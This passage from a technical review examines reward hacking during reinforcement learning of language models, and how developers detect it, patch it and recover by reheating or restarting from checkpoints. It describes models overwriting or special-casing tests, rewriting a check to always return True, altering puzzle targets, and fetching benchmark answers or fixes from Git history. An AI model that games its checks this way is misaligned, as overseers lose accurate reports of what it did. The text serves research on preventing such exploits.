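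To check for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues trained models only on problems that GRPO had failed to solve. They then scored the responses with both the process model used in training and a different one, Math-Shepherd.

| Training signal | Score from the process model used in training | Score from Math-Shepherd | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process model replaces the verifier | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
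| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

The first model had learned to write answers that its own scorer rated highly but the second scorer did not. The two scorers agreed more closely on VeriGate's answers, which suggests less hacking. But VeriGate produced no more correct answers than the other method on the problems where the model had been stuck. It did improve results on MATH-500, reaching 35.0% after this training, compared with 20.0% for GRPO trained on the same hard problems.

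The method would need changes for a patched coding run. A failed overwrite in Wu and Tang's environment still earns 0.5 for compiling, so the method would have to trigger when all responses in a group fail with the same reward, instead of when they all score zero. The scorer would also have to avoid counting test rewriting as progress. The advantages only compare steps within a group, so some steps get positive advantages even when all 16 responses are exploits, and a scorer that counted those exploits as progress could reinforce them.

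### Reheating a model that has learned an exploit

In Yang and colleagues' mathematics runs, many of the less likely responses were also correct, but this may not be true after a run that converged on an exploit. Suppose the developers block the old exploit by making the tests read-only but miss a second one, in which the model special-cases the tests. Reheating then raises the probability of special-casing as well as of correctly solving the task.

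| Response | Before reheating | After matching a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the read-only tests | 98.99% | 90.0% |
| Special-cases the tests, which still pays | 1% | 9.1% |
| Correct program | 0.01% | 0.9% |

After reheating, about 78% of groups of 16 would contain a special-cased solution and about 14% a correct program. If both earn full reward, training would reinforce special-casing, the second exploit, more often, because individual responses would use it about ten times as often as they would solve the problem correctly. Similarly, the models in Wu and Tang's runs returned to rewriting tests once they found a version that worked. Developers should therefore look for other exploits before reheating, for example by sampling the model at a higher temperature and reading the responses that pass.

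Reheating also rarely produces a correct response whose probability is negligible. At a temperature of 2, a probability of one in a trillion becomes about one in a million. With 64 groups of 16 responses per update, the model would produce about one success every 1,000 updates, even if the higher temperature did no harm to the rest of the program. Such a model needs correct examples or another outside signal.

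The converged runs for which researchers have measured accuracy were in a better position. After training on the "python" exploit, Qwen still answered 0.6% of the arithmetic problems correctly. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 would raise that to 1.4% if temperature affected overall accuracy as it affects the probability of a single choice. If all problems were also equally hard, the share of 16-rollout groups with a correct response would rise from 9% to 20%. Raising the temperature might shorten recovery in such a run, but training with the patched verifier would have some correct responses to reinforce even without it.

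As with entropy bonuses, average entropy is a poor measure of progress. At a temperature of 1.2, the push is about 105 times stronger on a token with a 90–10 split than on one where the alternative has a probability of 0.0001. Average entropy could therefore pass the 0.12 threshold while the model still overwrites the tests almost every time. Developers can instead estimate *q* under the patched verifier before and after reheating. If *q* has hardly changed, more reheating is likely to make the programs worse before it makes honest attempts common, and using a small set of correct programs would be a better next step.

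## Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

Developers who saved earlier checkpoints can return to one that still explores and solves the task, then train again from there with the patch in place, instead of trying to repair the collapsed model with reheating or supervised examples. Restarting removes the exploit, along with everything else the model learned after that checkpoint.

### Rolling back when entropy falls and reward stalls

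*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a rollback into the training of a 9-billion-parameter research agent. The agent answers questions about images by searching the web, opening pages and cropping pictures, in up to 75 rounds of tool use. A second language model compares each final answer with the known answer and scores it from 0 to 1. Each training step collects 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions.

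Late in training, the agent's entropy dropped sharply while its reward and validation scores stopped improving. A model should become more certain as it learns, so Tai and colleagues do not count falling entropy alone as a failure. Let *H̄*(*u*) be the average entropy and *ā*(*u*) the average answer score over the *w* updates up to update *u*. Their trigger fires when both of these conditions hold on several checks in a row:

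*H̄*(*u* − *w*) − *H̄*(*u*) ≥ *δ*_H  and  |*ā*(*u*) − *ā*(*u* − *w*)| ≤ *δ*_a

The trigger requires entropy to have fallen by at least *δ*_H and the score to have moved by no more than *δ*_a. Its description gives no values for the window, the number of checks or the two thresholds, so other developers would have to choose their own.

Tai and colleagues then restore both the weights and the optimizer's state from the last checkpoint before the collapse. An optimizer such as Adam stores running averages of recent gradients, and averages from the collapsed run would push the restored weights in the old direction for a while. They also raise the entropy bonus's coefficient to 0.005 and lower the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

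The researchers restarted their run from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, the model diverged from its reference more slowly, and its validation scores rose above those of the original continuation. They plot the entropy curves but do not state the values. At step 25, the resumed model answered 42.3% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-V³, a benchmark that requires web browsing and close inspection of images.

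It is hard to say which change helped, because the restart altered the entropy bonus and the learning rate together and also drew new rollouts. A lower learning rate alone could explain the slower divergence from the reference. No branch restarted from step 20 with the old settings, and with a single run, some of the gain could be luck.

The 42.3% score also depends on a budget of 75 tool rounds. The same model scored 35.7% with 50 rounds, in an evaluation that blocked pages containing the benchmark's answers. Tai and colleagues state the 75-round budget only for the resumed model's score, so the original branch may have had a different budget.

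The agent had not collapsed onto an exploit, and the trigger would probably miss an exploit. While an exploit spreads, entropy falls but reward rises, so the score is not flat. By the time reward levels off near its maximum, entropy may be too low to fall much further. After a patch, reward is flat again, but entropy is already low. Once developers know what the exploit looks like, they could instead trigger a rollback based on how often the agent uses it.

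A checkpoint with healthy entropy may already contain the beginnings of an exploit. In a rollout from step 16, the agent had to count the red life rings on a railing beside a hotel pool. It searched for the image's web address, found a page about BrowseComp-V³, and visited GitHub and Hugging Face to look for the question and its answer. It answered correctly after an image search for a hotel. If looking up benchmark answers had started to earn reward, the checkpoint at step 20 would have preserved that behavior.

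### An exploit that began in supervised data

An exploit can originate before the first checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* traces one to the supervised training that came before reinforcement learning. In the paper's arithmetic puzzle, the model edits two Python files. One holds the numbers, the target and the model's expression, and the other holds the checking function. The model earns its reward if the check passes.

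The model can cheat by changing the problem or the check. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one model changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another rewrote the checking function to always return True and left the expression empty. The researchers separately recorded the true reward, which is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem.

To prepare models for this task, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. In about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200 in all, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. They trained models on the retained solutions and then applied GRPO.

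Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, six never learned to exploit the check. The researchers then gave those six supervised training on a small number of cheating examples before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started reinforcement learning with almost no exploits, but their exploit rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn the exploit, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

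A second experiment held the supervised data at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating. When that share was 5%, the exploit rate levelled off at about 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. When it was 10% or 20%, the rate for these two models levelled off at 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, but got there sooner with more cheating examples.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. After supervised training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the checking function in nearly all of its exploits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that found an exploit without any examples, always changed the target instead.

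If the developers had returned to the start of reinforcement learning and left the loophole open, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would probably have learned the exploit again. They could not have predicted this from the exploit rate at that checkpoint, because it was nearly zero.

Reinforcement learning also made the model cheat in other ways. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, some of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by returning the expected values directly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after reinforcement learning. A patch that protects the checking function would not directly discourage this cheating. Restarting from an early enough checkpoint would remove it, which is an argument for restarting even when the model could escape the original exploit.

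### Penalties, prompts and clean data

The researchers tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All but the last started from the checkpoint after training on the cheating examples and before reinforcement learning.

| Remedy | Exploits | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mild instruction not to edit the check | Below 20% | About 0.4 |
| Strict instruction not to edit the check | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
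| Loophole disclosed in training prompts only | Almost none at test time | Low at first, then partly recovered |
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Cheating examples removed before supervised training | Near zero throughout | About 0.78 |

The instructions stopped the exploit sooner than the penalties did, but the model also became worse at the task, so a developer who tracked only the exploit rate would have chosen the wrong remedy.

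The penalties worked even though they left exploits with a higher reward than failures. With a penalty *p*, a caught exploit earns 1 − *p*, so at *p* = 0.75 it still earns 0.25, while a failure earns 0. Suppose a group contains *c* correct responses, *e* exploits and *f* failures. Leaving aside a small reward for formatting, the group's mean is:

(*c* + (1 − *p*)*e*) / (*c* + *e* + *f*)

An exploit falls below this mean, and so gets a negative advantage, only when:

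*c* / (*c* + *f*) > 1 − *p*

The left-hand side is the share of honest attempts that succeed. At *p* = 0.75, more than a quarter of honest attempts must succeed before training discourages the exploit, and at *p* = 0.25, more than three quarters must. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. The same penalties would therefore fail on a converged model, since most of its groups would contain no correct response.

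Removing the cheating examples gave the highest true reward of any remedy. This amounts to restarting from before supervised training with corrected data. The model hardly used the loophole, even though it stayed open throughout. Removing examples would not have been enough for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which both discovered an exploit without any. If they had been restarted with the loophole still open, they could have found it again.

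If developers have closed every loophole, examples of cheating in a model's earlier training matter much less, because cheating no longer earns reward. The checkpoint then only has to produce correct responses often enough for training to reinforce them. But developers can rarely be sure they have found every loophole, so a checkpoint from before the model first learned to cheat is safer.

### What going back costs

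Restarting repeats some training, so whether it saves time depends on how long the model would take to escape the exploit if training continued. In the worked example, escape time is proportional to 1/*q*₀, where *q*₀ is the probability of a correct response at the time of the patch. Prime Intellect's hidden-word experiment provides a rough estimate of the constant needed to convert this into training steps. Multiplying a word's initial frequency by the number of steps until half the stories used it gives 0.28 for "midnight", 0.21 for "ocean" and 0.14 for "copper". The comparison below therefore assumes that escape takes 0.2/*q*₀ steps.

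Suppose developers discover an exploit at step 400 and patch it properly. Suppose also that the model must stop using the exploit before it makes any other progress, and must then repeat every step since the checkpoint to regain what else it had learned. The values of *q* are invented for the example.

| Training resumes from | *q* | Steps to escape | Steps to repeat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
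| Step 400 | 0.01% | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Step 300 | 0.1% | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Step 200 | 2% | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Step 100 | 20% | 1 | 300 | 301 |
| Step 0 | 15% | 1 | 400 | 401 |

Restarting from step 200 takes the fewest total steps, because 2% of responses are still correct even though the exploit has already spread. Going back further hardly reduces the steps needed to escape the exploit and adds 100 steps of repeated training. If correct programs are ten times harder to amplify than a single word, the totals become 20,000, 2,100, 300, 310 and 413 steps, and step 200 is only narrowly the best choice. If the model has learned nothing else worth keeping, the repeated steps no longer count and step 100 is the better choice.

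Under the original assumptions, repeating 300 steps is worthwhile only if *q* at the end of the run is below about 0.07%. The converged models whose accuracy researchers have measured were well above this. At 0.6% to 2%, which covers the "python" runs and Wu and Tang's models, escape would take 10 to 33 steps, so those developers could simply continue. With the tenfold harder assumption, going back would take about 310 steps in total. Continuing would take only 100 steps at a *q* of 2%, but 330 at 0.6%, about the same as going back.

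The worked example also gives a much longer estimate of the escape time, based on how long the model trained on the exploit. If the model spent *T* steps on the exploit and a share *s* of its honest attempts succeed, escape takes about *T*(1 − *s*)/*s* steps. In Wu and Tang's runs, Phi spent about 175 steps on working exploits. If 15% of its honest attempts succeeded, roughly the share of problems it solved after training with protected tests, escape would take nearly 1,000 steps, compared with the 17 steps estimated from its measured *q* of 1.2%.

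Because these estimates differ so much, a short trial is more informative than a calculation. In the worked example, *q* takes half of the escape time to double. Developers can resume patched training from the final checkpoint and time the doubling. If *q* doubles in 40 steps, they can expect the whole escape to take about 80 steps. They need enough samples to detect the change, since 10,000 responses at a *q* of 0.1% contain only about ten correct ones.

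Some steps also take longer to repeat than others. In Tai and colleagues' run, generating rollouts took an average of 14.8 minutes per step over the first five steps, when the agent could use at most 25 rounds of tools, and 25.3 minutes per step after that. At the later average, repeating steps 21 to 25 would take about two hours of generation. Their reported total of 25 steps does not include the branch they abandoned.

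### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers who discover an exploit may have no record of how often it occurred earlier in training. If they saved the rollouts, they can rescore them with the patched verifier. At each training step, the share of responses that passed the old verifier but fail the new one approximates the exploit rate, and the share that passes the new one estimates *q*. Multi-turn agents require new rollouts from each checkpoint, because an agent might have acted differently once the patched environment blocked the exploit.

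The average value of *q* can make a checkpoint look better than it is, because the model's successes may all fall on a few easy problems. Developers can check for this by sampling 16 responses to each problem and calculating the share of problems with at least one success. The latest checkpoint at which that share is still reasonably high is a good first candidate for restarting.

They can then check how far the exploit had spread by that point, but finding no exploits in a sample doesn't show that the model never produces them. Before training, Wong and colleagues' model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of responses. At 256 rollouts per step, that is about one attempt every four steps. Even if 3,000 samples contain no exploit, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. Rescoring the supervised training data also helps, because in *Countdown-Code* the cheating was easier to find there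 than in the model's first rollouts.

*Search-E1* (2026) uses mean token entropy to choose which checkpoint of a search model starts the next round of training. In one round, entropy fell from 86% to 69% of its starting value between steps 60 and 100, while the number of distinct search paths among five rollouts fell from 3.84 to 3.02. Entropy was therefore a reasonable guide to variety. But the training involved no exploit, and average entropy barely reflects whether a model cheats, so it cannot replace the other two measurements.

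Developers also need to have saved a suitable checkpoint. *SimHack* predicts, before a run starts, when detectable exploits will begin, with a median error of 11.3%. If it predicted step 100, there would be about an even chance that exploits began between steps 89 and 111. Developers could save checkpoints more often from around step 80 and discard the extra ones if no exploits appeared. The forecast is less useful for estimating when the model first acquires the tendency to exploit, which may be much earlier.

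How much legitimate progress a restart loses depends on what the model was learning while it cheated. In *Countdown-Code*, true reward levelled off or fell once exploits took hold, so restarting from that point would have lost little. Li and colleagues' models kept solving LeetCode problems while they overwrote the tests, so a restart would have lost more.

Developers can save some of that progress by training the earlier checkpoint on correct responses from the abandoned run. But a response that solves the problem and also overwrites the tests would pass a patched verifier, and training on it would teach the earlier model to overwrite tests. Since fewer than 200 cheating examples were enough to start an exploit in *Countdown-Code*, developers should filter these responses by what they do as well as by whether they pass. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes such a filter for a command-line agent.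 Its developers audit the commands, tool outputs and submitted solutions, and exclude confirmed exploits from training because these can contaminate supervised data.

### What developers disclose

Developers tend to say more about how they closed a loophole than about what they did with the affected model. *Kevin* (2025) is an exception. Its developers trained a model to write CUDA kernels, programs that run on graphics processors. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference code it was supposed to replace. The developers attribute the copying to a scarcity of correct responses, which also brought the exploit back in Wu and Tang's runs.

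The developers responded by switching to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B. This is a restart from a different model rather than an earlier checkpoint, but it serves the same purpose because correct responses are more common from the beginning. The stronger model still found a partial exploit, rewriting only simple operations and leaving computationally intensive ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The developers therefore still had to patch the reward, giving zero to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

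In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi intervened even earlier. After seeing exploits in early experiments, the team wrote training examples based on them for mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning. The team also searched the environments for loopholes and found many that the model had not used during training and that the existing clean-up did not cover. In one case, an agent assigned to repair a bug guessed that a later version of the package contained the fix and looked up which versions were available. A model restarted in the same environments could eventually have found the remaining loopholes.

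*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports exploits that appeared during training, including agents that found the official fix in the version history. The developers disabled Git commands and hid the folder that stores the history. One of their trained models improved from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, by step 208. Their description of the safeguards doesn't specify whether that model came from a run that had already learned to cheat. *Maco-RL* also reports exploits in early training and evaluation experiments. On one repair to Django, a web framework, the model retrieved the fix with a single Git command. When developers find exploits this early, restarting loses little training progress.

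*Avalon-M1* instead merged its 305 fixes during the run. Its model trained on 147 environments, and its average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 steps. Rolling back because of an exploit in one environment would have discarded progress from the others. Continuing was also less risky than in a single-task run, since most environments could keep rewarding legitimate solutions while the developers repaired the rest.
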